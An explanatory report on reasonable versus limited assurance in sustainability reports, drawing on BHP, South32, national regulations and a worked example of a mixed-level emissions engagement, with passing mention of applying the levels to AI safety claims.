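# Reasonable and limited assurance in one report: sustainability metrics and AI safety claims

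## What reasonable and limited assurance mean, and how one report can carry both

Assurance is work in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence on someone else's information and publishes a conclusion about it. The audit of a company's accounts is a familiar example. Companies also buy assurance for their sustainability reports, which cover topics such as greenhouse gas emissions, workplace injuries and water use. This assurance comes at two levels. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, takes extensive work. Limited assurance takes less and leaves a greater risk that the practitioner has missed a serious error. Many companies get reasonable assurance on a few emissions figures and limited assurance on the rest of the same report. AI developers now publish safety reports that combine measured test scores with broad judgments about a model's behaviour, which raises the question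 of whether a practitioner could apply the two levels to those claims in the same way.

For example, in the mining company BHP's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the accounting firm EY signed a single report with conclusions at both levels. EY gave reasonable assurance on the greenhouse gases from BHP's own operations and from the energy it buys. It gave limited assurance on most of the other sustainability information, including an injury rate of 4.5 per million hours worked and the group's water figures. The two conclusions already appear one under the other in BHP's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), with reasonable assurance on the same categories of emissions. A report like this is called a mixed-level report, and the international standard-setter calls the engagement behind it "combined".

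### Parties, criteria and errors that matter

An assurance engagement has three parties. The company's management prepares the information and is responsible for it. The practitioner (EY here, though a practitioner need not be an accountant) checks it. The intended users, such as shareholders, lenders, regulators or the communities around a mine, rely on the result.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for this work, and its newest one for sustainability is ISSA 5000. According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), consulting work and readiness assessments usually do not meet the definition of assurance, because only the company would use the result. ISSA 5000 applies only to engagements in which the company does the measuring and the practitioner checks it.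 It does not cover "direct engagements", in which the practitioner also takes the measurements.

Criteria are the rules the company uses to measure its figures and the practitioner uses to check them. BHP reports its emissions under the Australian climate reporting standard, AASB S2, and its water figures under a guide from the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body. Its safety disclosures follow its own published criteria. Assurance at either level is about whether the figures follow the criteria. If a company narrowed its definition of a recordable injury, its injury rate could fall and the new figure would still be correct under that definition.

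Practitioners aim to find material misstatements, not every error. An error or omission is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the information. South32, another Australian miner, reported direct emissions of 5.9 million tonnes for the year to June 2026, a figure that the accounting firm KPMG audited in South32's *Independent Auditors' Review and Audit Report* (2026). An error of a few hundred tonnes would hardly change anyone's view of the company, but leaving out a whole smelter would.

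Those direct emissions, from a company's own sources, are Scope 1. Scope 2 emissions come from the energy it buys. South32's were 14.3 million tonnes, by the method that reflects the company's own power contracts. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of the value chain, from suppliers to customers, and South32 estimated these at 28.6 million tonnes. BHP's Scope 3 figure was 383.8 million tonnes, with the largest share from the processing of its iron ore and steelmaking coal. Other companies do most of that processing.

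### The two levels and their conclusions

The IAASB defines both levels by the risk that remains when the practitioner has finished. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), which contains the full text of the standard, calls this engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, as long as it is still acceptable in the circumstances.

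Engagement risk has three components. A figure may be prone to error (inherent risk), the company's controls may fail to catch the error (control risk), and the practitioner's procedures may miss it too (detection risk). Practitioners directly influence only detection risk, through the procedures they choose. In an invented example, a figure has a 20 per cent chance of being materially wrong after the company's controls have run. If the practitioner's tests would miss such an error one time in twenty, the risk of wrongly passing the figure is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. If lighter tests would miss it half the time, the risk is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 per cent.

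LRQA's *GHG Data Assurance Statement* for the consultancy ERM describes limited assurance, the lighter of the two, as concentrating on aggregated data, whereas reasonable assurance would involve physically checking source data at sites.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test samples, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Some sustainability information also concerns future events, which nobody can check in advance.

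The terms vary by country. EY and KPMG, writing under Australian rules, call reasonable assurance an "audit" and limited assurance a "review". In the assurance report for the American packaging company Novolex, reasonable assurance is called an "examination".

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of missing a material misstatement | Acceptably low | Higher, but acceptable in the circumstances |
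| Work | Extensive | Different in nature and timing, and less of it |
| Form of conclusion | Positive: in the practitioner's opinion, the information meets the criteria | Negative: nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that it does not |
| EY's wording for BHP | "In our opinion", the emissions information "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the law | "we have not become aware of any matter" to suggest that the other information fails its criteria |
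| Other names | Audit, examination | Review |

In the negative form, the practitioner reports having searched to a limited extent and seen no sign of a material misstatement. A practitioner who does see a sign has to investigate until the matter is clear. A reader's confidence in the conclusion should depend on how thoroughly the practitioner searched.

Since the practitioner can plan the work for each piece of information separately, one engagement can include both levels. The IAASB allows different levels for different topics, or for different aspects of one topic, and considers it important for users to know which information had which level. Its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) offer practitioners model wording. Companies differ in how they divide the information between reports. At BHP, EY put everything into one report. At South32, KPMG signed a mixed-level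 report to the shareholders, with limited assurance on specified governance and strategy disclosures and reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It then signed a separate report to the directors, with limited assurance only, on fatalities, water, Scope 3 emissions and some other items. Readers need both South32 reports to find the level for all three scopes.

### Limited assurance is a range

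Reasonable assurance is close to the level readers know from financial audits. Limited assurance covers a much wider range. According to the IAASB, it runs from just above the point where users' confidence rises by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount to just below reasonable assurance. The practitioner must aim for a "meaningful" level within that range and use professional judgment to decide what is meaningful. ISSA 5000 sets no minimum amount of further testing for limited assurance, but the practitioner still needs enough evidence to support the conclusion. The standard also doesn't define either level as a percentage, such as 95 or 99 per cent confidence for reasonable assurance.

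Two limited assurance conclusions can therefore have identical wording but rest on very different amounts of work. For its limited assurance report at South32, KPMG made enquiries and tested samples at head office and at three named operations: Worsley Alumina, Hillside Aluminium and the manganese miner GEMCO. EY's summary of its reviews at BHP lists interviews, committee minutes, analytical checks and comparison with underlying records. It names no sites, but the list is not exhaustive, so EY staff may well have visited some. Neither firm gives hours or sample sizes. Outside readers have little else to help them judge where in the range a conclusion falls, so they can make only a rough guess.

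### Precision, performance and coverage

A figure can receive reasonable assurance and still be imprecise. EY gave reasonable assurance on BHP's Scope 1 and 2 emissions and warned, in the same report, that they carry "significant measurement uncertainty", partly because the science behind the emission factors is incomplete. Methane made up 12 per cent of those emissions, and during the year BHP was still drilling at its Saraji coal mine to learn more about methane concentrations in the ground. The practitioner tests whether the company applied the right method to the right inputs, which does not reduce the uncertainty in the method itself. Conversely, KPMG gave limited assurance on South32's figure of one fatality for the year, a count with almost no measurement uncertainty.

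The level of assurance also does not measure a company's performance. KPMG's conclusion on that fatality count was clean, meaning that nothing led it to believe the count was wrong, but the count itself is bad news. A company whose emissions had doubled could receive the same positive opinion as one that had halved them, provided both had counted properly. An opinion on this year's emissions also does not cover next decade's. BHP says it is on track for its 2030 emissions target, but EY stated that it gave no assurance on whether the targets and forecasts in the report are achievable.

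Coverage is how much of a document the practitioner examined, and it varies independently of the level of assurance. BHP had broad coverage for limited assurance and narrow coverage for reasonable assurance. ISSA 5000 lets an engagement cover all of a company's sustainability information or only part of it. The practitioner reads the rest of the document, called "other information", for material inconsistencies but gives no conclusion on it.

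A single table can include both figures that the assurance covers and figures that it doesn't. South32 printed its Scope 1 and 2 emissions for 2026 beside those for 2025 and 2024. KPMG audited only the 2026 figures and stated that it gave no assurance on the earlier ones. A previous engagement may have covered them, but a reader who works out a trend from that table is comparing an audited number with two that this audit did not cover.

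### The standards in use

Accountants have so far signed most of their sustainability assurance reports under two older IAASB standards. ISAE 3000 (Revised) is the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and ISAE 3410 covers greenhouse gas statements. The practitioner who gave limited assurance on the lift maker Schindler's 2024 indicators worked under both.

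ISSA 5000 takes over for sustainability information. According to the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, it applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, or to information as at a specific date on or after that day, and practitioners may use it earlier. For companies that report by calendar year, the first period covered is 2027, and most of those reports will appear in 2028. KPMG has already applied it to South32's year to June 2026, together with the Australian version, ASSA 5000, which EY used at BHP. The IAASB planned to withdraw ISAE 3410 when ISSA 5000 takes effect. ISAE 3000 (Revised) remains for subjects outside sustainability, which presumably include AI safety reports.

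Practitioners who are not accountants may use ISSA 5000 if they meet its ethics and quality management requirements, or others at least as demanding. Many of them work under ISO 14064-3, an international standard for verifying greenhouse gas statements, which has the same two levels of assurance. The testing company Intertek used it to give reasonable assurance on a motor supplier's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in its *Independent Reasonable Assurance Opinion to TECO Australia* (2025). The certification firm UL Solutions used it to check an emissions calculator at the limited level. Because ISO 14064-3 covers only greenhouse gas information, a practitioner who must also reach a conclusion on injury rates or water use needs another standard alongside it.

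## Which metrics get which level, and why

A company that wants a mixed-level report must first decide which metrics to raise to reasonable assurance. Companies usually raise Scope 1 and 2 emissions and leave the rest at limited assurance, as BHP and South32 did. The decision depends on how accurate a figure is, the demand for it, the legal minimum and the cost of the extra work.

### What makes a metric worth raising

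Four of the six main factors concern the figure itself: whether it rests on meter readings and invoices, whether the company controls the data, whether the criteria are settled, and how mature the company's internal controls are. The other two are cost and demand from investors or lenders. The table applies all six to a typical industrial company. Its entries are rough judgements, and several would be different for a bank or a software company.

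| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Injury rates | Workforce data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Fuel meters and invoices, but estimates for leaks | Electricity meters and invoices | Mostly estimates and industry averages | Incident logs and hours worked | Payroll and personnel records |
| Company's control of the data | High at sites it runs | High, with the supplier's bill as a cross-check | Low | High for staff, lower for contractors | High for staff, lower for contractors |
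| Criteria | Settled | Settled | Published, but with wide choice of method | Often the company's own definitions | Differ between countries and companies |
| Internal controls | Often mature at large emitters | Shared with bill payment | New | Long-standing, but dependent on people reporting injuries | Strong for payroll, weaker elsewhere |
| Investor or lender demand | Strong | Strong | Growing, but disputed | Strong in dangerous industries | Weaker |
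| Extra cost of reasonable assurance | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate to high | Moderate |

Scope 2 emissions are usually the easiest metric to raise from limited to reasonable assurance. The electricity supplier meters the power and sends a bill, so the practitioner has a document from outside the company that the finance staff had their own reasons to check before paying. The rest of the calculation is mostly multiplying by an emission factor.

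Scope 1 is nearly as easy when the emissions come from fuel that the company buys and burns. Leaks are harder because no invoice records them. The September edition of *GHG assurance snapshot* (2025), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), lists the matters that assurance practitioners found most significant. These include whether leaked Scope 1 emissions are reported completely and accurately, and Scope 3 problems such as estimating emissions from money spent.

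Companies depend on other people's data for Scope 3, and some Scope 3 emissions are much harder to report than others. HKICPA, Hong Kong's institute of accountants, studied 105 of the largest companies listed there, 69 of which reported some Scope 3 emissions. Fifty of the 69 reported business travel, for which a company has tickets and invoices. Only six reported the processing of products they had sold, which is the largest part of BHP's Scope 3 figure. HKICPA's explanations for the gap include a limited view of customers' data, complex calculations and little power to monitor what customers do. HKICPA also cites the strategic risk of drawing attention to a product's full climate impact, which is unrelated to data quality.

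A company could therefore raise business travel to reasonable assurance and leave the rest of Scope 3 at limited. A miner that did this would pay for the higher level on a tiny part of the total.

An injury rate is a count of injuries divided by hours worked, and the difficulty is checking that the count is complete. A hypothetical metals company has 200 sites, but four smelters use 95 per cent of its electricity. A practitioner who checks the smelters' power bills has covered nearly all of Scope 2. The injuries, however, are spread across all 200 sites, and the error that matters most is an injury that nobody logged. Sampling the log can't find that injury, so the practitioner has to check clinic records or insurance claims, or interview workers.

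Workforce data fall in between. Headcount and pay come from payroll systems that the financial auditor already examines, so a practitioner could probably give reasonable assurance on headcount at modest cost. Data on contractors, training hours and staff turnover are less tidy, and definitions differ between countries.

Demand and cost can outweigh all of this. A lender that ties a loan's interest rate to one metric has a reason to want the higher level of assurance on that metric only. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), considered cost when it drew up a short list of indicators for reasonable assurance. Outlook Business' *SEBI’s Got Indian Thoughts On ESG Push* quotes SEBI's two aims as enhancing credibility and "limiting the cost of compliance".

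It is probably best for a company to start with what readers need. If no reader would act differently on a figure because it had reasonable assurance, the company gains little by moving it up from limited assurance, however good the records. For the other metrics, the company can check whether each figure traces back to source records at every large site. If it doesn't, limited assurance is the realistic level until the records improve.

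### How common mixing is

Mixed-level reports are a minority. The clearest counts come from New Zealand, where companies under the mandatory climate reporting rules must get at least limited assurance on their emissions. They may choose limited assurance, reasonable assurance or a mix, as XRB explains in its guide for readers.

The June edition of XRB's *GHG assurance snapshot* (2025) covers 31 climate statements, of which 24 had limited assurance only. Of the other seven, four appear to have had reasonable assurance throughout and three a mix of the two levels. In the mixed cases, Scopes 1 and 2 had reasonable assurance and Scope 3 had limited. By September the count had grown to 79 statements with assured emissions, of which 67 had limited assurance only. Of the other 12, seven appear to have had reasonable assurance throughout and five a mix. The September count probably includes most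 of the June statements, so the two should not be added together.

On those figures, about 6 per cent of the 79 statements were mixed, or 9 per cent if the order is the other way round. But only 30 of the 79 companies had a practitioner check any of their Scope 3 emissions, so the rest could not have mixed along the usual line. If all five mixed reports split between Scopes 1 and 2 and Scope 3, as in June, they make up one in six of those 30, compared with three in 11 in June. These numbers are small, but mixing seems fairly common among companies that have Scope 3 assured.

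More often, some figures are assured and others are not. Of the 49 companies in XRB's September count that reported at least some Scope 3 emissions, 19 left them out of the assurance engagement. The rules allowed this for periods ending before 31 December 2025. In Hong Kong, HKICPA found that 69 of the 105 companies had a practitioner check their emissions, and 52 of those 69 had only Scopes 1 and 2 checked. The other 17 also had Scope 3 emissions checked, but often in only one or two categories. HKICPA did not count how many companies used each level of assurance.

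The largest survey, by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accountancy bodies, AICPA and CIMA, covered about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the companies had assurance on at least some of their sustainability disclosures in 2024. In the same study, limited assurance made up 83 per cent of engagements worldwide and 99 per cent in the United States (Morrison, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*, 2026).

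Neither set of figures separates mixed engagements, so a mixed report could be in the 83 per cent or in the other 17. In New Zealand, 12 of 79 statements (15 per cent) had something above limited assurance, which is close to the worldwide figure. If mixed reports made up the same share of that group elsewhere, they would be between 5 and 10 per cent of all engagements. That is a rough guess from one small country, and XRB counted only emissions. A practitioner who also covers injuries and water has more metrics to divide between levels.

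The level of assurance also varies with the type of practitioner. According to IFAC's *A Deep Dive into Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023), 97 per cent of accounting firms' engagements in 2021 were at the limited level, compared with 58 per cent for other providers, such as certification and engineering firms. Most of the accounting firms' engagements covered several topics, while most of those by other providers covered only one, typically emissions.

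A company might therefore hire an engineering firm for a higher level of assurance on emissions and an accounting firm for limited assurance on everything else. That would produce two single-level reports, which a survey of reports would not count as mixed. This arrangement can't have been very common in 2021, since IFAC found 913 assurance reports for roughly 850 companies.

Emissions are also the topic practitioners assure most often. In the same 2021 data, 94 per cent of engagements covered emissions, 82 per cent other environmental topics, 74 per cent social topics and 56 per cent governance. Emissions were still the most widely assured category in 2023, according to IFAC's *The State of Play*. A company considering reasonable assurance on emissions has therefore often had limited assurance on them for some years, and its staff know what a practitioner will ask for.

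### Laws that set the level

California, India and Australia specify assurance levels in their rules, but none currently requires a company to get two levels on the same year's figures. California's statute sets such a split for 2030. India planned one but withdrew half of it before it took effect. Australia moves whole reports from one level to the next.

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state. The current text is in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 154* (2025). Companies must get limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. For Scope 3, they must get limited assurance from 2030, with no later move to reasonable assurance.

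The legislators also made other allowances for Scope 3. Companies may use industry averages and proxy data for it. They face no penalty for a Scope 3 misstatement made in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and until 2030 the state can penalise them on Scope 3 only for failing to file. The maximum penalty under the law is $500,000 a year.

The timetable has already slipped. The state's Air Resources Board, CARB, required no assurance on the first reports, according to a notice on the legal site Mondaq. It was considering limited assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 from 2027 and had left the 2030 step to later rules. CARB's first regulation took effect on 12 October 2026 (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026). Its proposed rules for 2027 would require the assurance report to identify the level of assurance and the emissions covered, according to Fenwick's *CARB Previews 2027 SB 253 Reporting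 Rules and Confirms Delayed 2026 Deadline*.

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled on a free-speech challenge by business groups. It let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand and held that the Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the reasoning. Other firms hold the Scope 3 data, so a company must collect it from them or estimate it. The court considered neither method accurate enough to justify forcing companies to publish the figures when the state had less burdensome options, such as making its own estimates. It also considered the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions too weak.

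The court's reasoning is close to an assurance practitioner's. The company's lack of control over Scope 3 data makes it hard to provide more than limited assurance, and it also helped persuade the court that the state probably cannot compel the disclosure.

The ruling is preliminary. The lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 provision can be separated from the rest of the law. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The law does include a clause declaring its provisions separable. If the court separates them and Scope 3 stays blocked, California's legal split disappears, because every figure the law still covers will need the same level of assurance. A federal rule is unlikely to replace it, since the Securities and Exchange Commission's climate rule is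 headed for rescission (Duman, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*, 2026).

India's securities regulator, SEBI, set a higher level of assurance for a company's own figures than for those of its suppliers and customers. In 2023 it required the 150 largest listed companies to get reasonable assurance on the BRSR Core, its short list of environmental, social and governance indicators, and planned to extend the requirement to the top 1,000 by 2026–27. For data from suppliers and customers, it set limited assurance from 2025–26 on a "comply or explain" basis, as its board memo on the Indian legal site TaxGuru shows.

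The two levels never applied together. SEBI decided in December 2024 to let companies choose between assurance and a looser check called an "assessment", and issued the circular in March 2025. The amended rule, which TaxGuru reproduces, keeps the timetable but requires only "assessment or assurance" of the BRSR Core. The Indian research institute CEEW compares this with the EU, which has also retreated from its plans for stricter assurance.

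Australia's timetable depends on how many years a company has been reporting. *ASSA 5010 Timeline for Audits and Reviews of Information in Sustainability Reports* (2025), from the country's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), sets out the timetable for the largest companies as follows.

| Year of reporting | Financial years starting | Required assurance |
|---|---|---|
| First | January 2025 to June 2026 | Limited, on governance, some strategy disclosures, and Scopes 1 and 2 |
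| Second and third | July 2026 to June 2028 | Limited, on the whole sustainability report |
| Fourth onwards | From July 2028 | Reasonable, on the whole sustainability report |

Here limited assurance first extends to more disclosures, and then all of them move to reasonable assurance at the same time. Scope 3 emissions come under limited assurance one reporting year after Scope 1, but both move to reasonable assurance in the same year. In that year, the previous year's comparative figures may stay at the limited level, so one report can contain both levels. Companies may also go beyond the minimum at any time.

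### What companies choose when they have a choice

The Australian timetable shows that the mix at BHP and South32 was voluntary. Both reported on a financial year that began in July 2025, their first under the new rules, so the law required only limited assurance on Scopes 1 and 2. Both paid for reasonable assurance instead. BHP had done so since at least 2020, before the timetable existed.

The same rule probably explains why South32 has two assurance reports. KPMG's report to the shareholders matches the first-year list, and the topics the law did not yet require went into the separate report to the directors.

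Other companies divide their metrics differently. Intertek's engagement for the motor supplier TECO Australia covered only Scopes 1 and 2, so there was no second assurance level to mark.

India departs most clearly from the usual split, because large companies there get reasonable assurance on social and governance indicators as well as emissions. In June 2026 CEEW published a count from the 2024–25 filings of 995 of the 1,000 largest listed companies. Among the top 250, which had to get a check, 235 had assurance on the BRSR Core, and 98 per cent of those chose the reasonable level. Smaller companies had no obligation. Among those that bought assurance anyway, companies ranked 251 to 500 divided almost evenly between the two levels, and 70 per cent of those ranked below 500 chose limited. The level in India therefore varies more visibly with company size than with the type of metric. CEEW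 also found that 83 of the 235 had assurance on indicators outside the BRSR Core, but did not give the levels for those.

### Whether companies raise only what will pass

Companies have an incentive to choose for reasonable assurance only the metrics that are sure to pass. A company that moves a weak figure up to that level risks a modified conclusion, in which the practitioner reports a material problem or a gap in the evidence. IFAC (2024) warned that such conclusions may occur in the first years of new requirements. It cited the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which auditors report on companies' controls over their accounts. The share of adverse reports under the Act was at first double the present level.

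The results so far fit the suspicion but don't confirm it. All 79 assurance reports in XRB's September count were clean, including the 67 at the limited level, so the clean record doesn't show that companies chose the metrics for reasonable assurance with special care. Companies may also have fixed errors before the practitioner signed, which is one benefit of assurance but doesn't appear in the conclusion.

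Two choices in the Australian reports are hard to explain by a preference for easy passes alone. BHP chose reasonable assurance for emissions that include methane, for which EY warned of significant measurement uncertainty, although the law would have accepted limited assurance. South32 kept limited assurance for its count of one fatality, though this was probably among the easiest figures in the report to check, even with the need to make sure that nobody had missed a contractor's death. Demand for assurance explains both choices better. Investors use emissions to compare companies and judge financial risk, and the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". Readers care a great deal about fatalities, but they may feel little need for a stronger opinion on a count of one.

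The Indian figures are better evidence, because SEBI chose the indicators and the companies could not leave out the awkward ones. Nearly all of the top 250 had reasonable assurance on the list even after SEBI had allowed something easier. But the new circular came out in the last days of the financial year, which ends in March, and most of these companies had probably hired their practitioners by then. Filings for 2025–26 will be more informative, because a sharp fall from 98 per cent would mean that many of the large companies were only following the earlier rule.

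Fear of failing probably explains much of what companies leave out of reasonable assurance, especially Scope 3. It explains much less about why they raise emissions data to that level but not headcount or fatalities, which would pass at least as easily. Readers should still treat the selection as management's choice, because a company can leave its injury records at the limited level without giving a reason, whether the records are poor or they are excellent and it sees no demand for more.

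Australia will provide a stronger test. For financial years starting from July 2028, its largest companies must get reasonable assurance on everything in the sustainability report, including Scope 3. If modified conclusions then become common for Scope 3 but stay rare for Scopes 1 and 2, companies' earlier choices about what to submit for reasonable assurance were at least partly a way to avoid them. Figures outside the statutory report, such as injury rates, will remain voluntary, so a company like BHP could still publish two levels of assurance side by side, though it would divide the metrics between them differently.

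## Carrying out one engagement at two levels

The steps of a mixed-level engagement come in the same order at both levels: accepting the work, setting materiality, assessing risks, testing, and evaluating errors. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISSA 5000, most requirements apply to both levels. Requirements that apply only to limited assurance have an L after the paragraph number, and those that apply only to reasonable assurance have an R. The practitioner follows the L paragraphs for figures under limited assurance and the R paragraphs for figures under reasonable assurance.

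A hypothetical manufacturer has Scope 1 emissions of 400,000 tonnes, Scope 2 emissions of 100,000 tonnes and Scope 3 emissions of 4,500,000 tonnes. It wants reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 and limited assurance on Scope 3.

### Accepting the engagement

Before accepting the engagement, the practitioner checks several preconditions. People must be able to identify the subject and measure it consistently. The criteria must be suitable and available to readers. Management must have a reasonable basis for its figures, and the practitioner must expect to obtain enough evidence to support a conclusion.

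Suitable criteria are complete, neutral, understandable and relevant to readers' decisions. They are also reliable, meaning that different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.

None of these conditions is looser for limited assurance. Under ISSA 5000, if the criteria are unsuitable, "this cannot be overcome by changing the level of assurance". Likewise, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. ISAE 3000 (Revised), the general standard for other subjects, has the same two rules.

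Limited assurance therefore still requires a claim that can be checked. Suppose the manufacturer also writes that it is a trusted partner to the towns around its plants. Without an agreed way to measure trust, two practitioners could conduct the same interviews and reach opposite conclusions, and doing fewer interviews would not resolve the disagreement. The company could instead report the share of residents who said in a survey that they trust it, and publish the questions and the sampling method. A practitioner could then give either level of assurance on that claim.

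Scope 3 emissions are uncertain, but a practitioner can still check them. The criteria allow estimates, and the practitioner can check whether the company made them as the criteria prescribe.

The practitioner also needs the same access to evidence at both levels, even though limited assurance normally uses less of it, because a problem may come up that takes much more work to resolve, and the records for that work have to exist. If the company's records are so poor that a clean conclusion is unlikely, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text suggests consulting work or "agreed-upon procedures" first. In agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without a conclusion. The practitioner can also accept the engagement for only the disclosures that have suitable criteria.

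When deciding whether a mixed-level engagement has a rational purpose, the practitioner may consider whether there is "sufficient justification" for the different levels. ISSA 5000 gives no examples of a good justification at that point, but it does warn against a related practice, which is to have the good news assured and leave the bad news out of the engagement. A practitioner would have reason to object if the manufacturer wanted reasonable assurance on every figure that had improved and limited assurance on every figure that had got worse.

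The other question is whether limited assurance on that figure would be meaningful to its readers. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance readers need for it to be meaningful. Under the standard, some consequences are so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. So a practitioner may have to refuse limited assurance for a claim even though it is checkable and the criteria are sound.

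The engagement letter must then state the level of assurance for each piece of information. This prevents the company from moving a figure to a lower level later because the work is going badly. Being unable to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance on Scope 1 is not an acceptable reason to change it to limited assurance. The company also may not withdraw a figure from the engagement to avoid a modified conclusion. A real change in what readers need, or a misunderstanding about what the company was buying, can justify a lower level. Even then, the practitioner may not disregard the evidence gathered before the change.

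### Setting materiality

Materiality, the size or kind of error that could influence readers, is also the same at both levels. It depends on what readers need to know, and they need the same accuracy from a figure whether the practitioner tests it heavily or lightly. The same rule appears in ISAE 3000 (Revised). A practitioner who gives limited assurance accepts a greater chance of missing a material error, but cannot treat a larger error as immaterial.

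Materiality varies between disclosures. In an example from ISSA 5000, readers will probably tolerate a larger error in a figure for ordinary waste than in one for radioactive waste. For numerical disclosures, the practitioner can set the threshold as a percentage of the reported figure or of a related benchmark, but the standard doesn't fix the percentage. At 5 per cent, the manufacturer's thresholds are 20,000 tonnes for Scope 1, 5,000 for Scope 2 and 225,000 for Scope 3.

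If the practitioner used the total of 5 million tonnes as the benchmark for everything, a 5 per cent threshold would be 250,000 tonnes. The company could then leave out Scope 2 altogether, and the omission would be only 40 per cent of the threshold.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose the manufacturer has ten plants, the team tests each one separately, and each plant has left out 2,500 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions. No single omission comes near 20,000 tonnes, but together they total 25,000. To guard against this, the practitioner plans the tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality. This amount normally has to be lower when the data come in more separate pieces. Practitioners must set it for numerical disclosures at both levels of assurance.

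An error below the threshold can still be material because of what it hides. If the manufacturer had promised to keep Scope 1 below 405,000 tonnes and the true figure was 408,000, the error would be only 2 per cent of the reported number, but readers would wrongly believe that the company had met its target.

### Assessing the risks

From here, the work differs much more between the two levels. For limited assurance, the practitioner assesses the risk of material misstatement for each disclosure. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner also has to break each disclosure into assertions, the separate things a company implies when it publishes a figure. ISSA 5000 lists seven groups of assertions. For the manufacturer's Scope 1 figure, they would look roughly like this.

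| Assertion | What could go wrong with Scope 1 |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | The company counts fuel that it bought but never burned |
| Responsibility | It counts emissions that belong to a joint venture partner |
| Completeness | It leaves out a small plant or a leaking valve |
| Accuracy | It uses the wrong emission factor for its coal |
| Cut-off | It puts December's fuel in January |
| Presentation | It reports leaks under the heading for transport |
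| Consistency | It changes its method without saying so |

The breakdown matters because different errors need different tests. A practitioner who traces recorded fuel purchases back to invoices will find wrong quantities, but won't find a plant that nobody recorded. Finding omissions takes a test in the other direction, such as starting from a list of the company's sites or walking around a plant, then checking that each source appears in the data.

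A practitioner who makes a single risk assessment for the whole disclosure could rate Scope 1 as moderately risky and then test only its accuracy. Practitioners can also use assertions for limited assurance, and this would probably be worth the extra work for a figure like Scope 3, where whole categories can be missing.

At both levels, practitioners place each risk on a spectrum by how likely the error is and how large it would be. The IAASB's implementation guide explains that an unlikely error can rank high if it would be very large, while a likely but small one normally would not. The higher the risk, the more persuasive the evidence has to be.

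The practitioner may treat a group of metrics as one disclosure if readers are more likely to look at the group than at each metric. When the engagement covers only a few selected metrics, the practitioner would ordinarily assess each one separately, because readers probably care about them individually.

The levels also require different amounts of knowledge about the company's internal controls. For limited assurance, the practitioner can learn about the controls by asking staff, and needs to know only the results of the company's own risk assessment and monitoring. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must do more than ask staff, and must judge whether those processes suit the company, whether management has created a culture of honesty, and whether the relevant controls would work as designed and are in use. The practitioner must also assume a high risk at every company that managers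 could override the controls, and test the adjustments managers made while compiling the figures. The limited assurance paragraphs don't include that assumption.

In a mixed-level engagement, the reasonable assurance work may reveal problems that also affect the figures under limited assurance. If the team finds that staff can overwrite the Scope 1 spreadsheet without review, and the same staff compile Scope 3 the same way, the practitioner can't ignore this when assessing Scope 3. ISSA 5000 has no separate procedure for passing findings from one level to the other, but it requires the practitioner to consider all the evidence obtained and the key members of the team to discuss where the disclosures are prone to error.

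At both levels, the IAASB allows practitioners to do no further testing where the risk is low enough, but for reasonable assurance they must still consider testing any material disclosure directly. A limited assurance conclusion on a long list of metrics may therefore cover some that the practitioner never tested individually, beyond the initial risk assessment and agreeing the published information to the company's records. The conclusion would be worded the same way for those metrics as for the rest.

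### Testing the figures

Practitioners choose from the same kinds of test at both levels. They inspect documents, watch staff work, recalculate figures, ask questions, and compare the data with their expectations. Sometimes only the amount of testing differs. For the manufacturer, the plan might look like this.

| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions (tonnes) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 4,500,000 |
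| Level | Reasonable | Reasonable | Limited |
| Materiality at 5 per cent (tonnes) | 20,000 | 5,000 | 225,000 |
| Main risks | Leaks, missing sites, wrong emission factors | Missing bills, wrong factors for power contracts | Missing categories, unsuitable averages, poor supplier data |
| Typical procedures | Visit the largest plants; trace a sample of fuel entries to invoices and meters; test controls over data entry; check emission factors against government publications; recalculate | Compare consumption with suppliers' bills; ask suppliers to confirm some of it; read the power contracts; predict each site's emissions and investigate differences | Ask staff how they chose categories and methods; compare trends with purchases and sales; recalculate a few large categories; agree the total to the company's workings |

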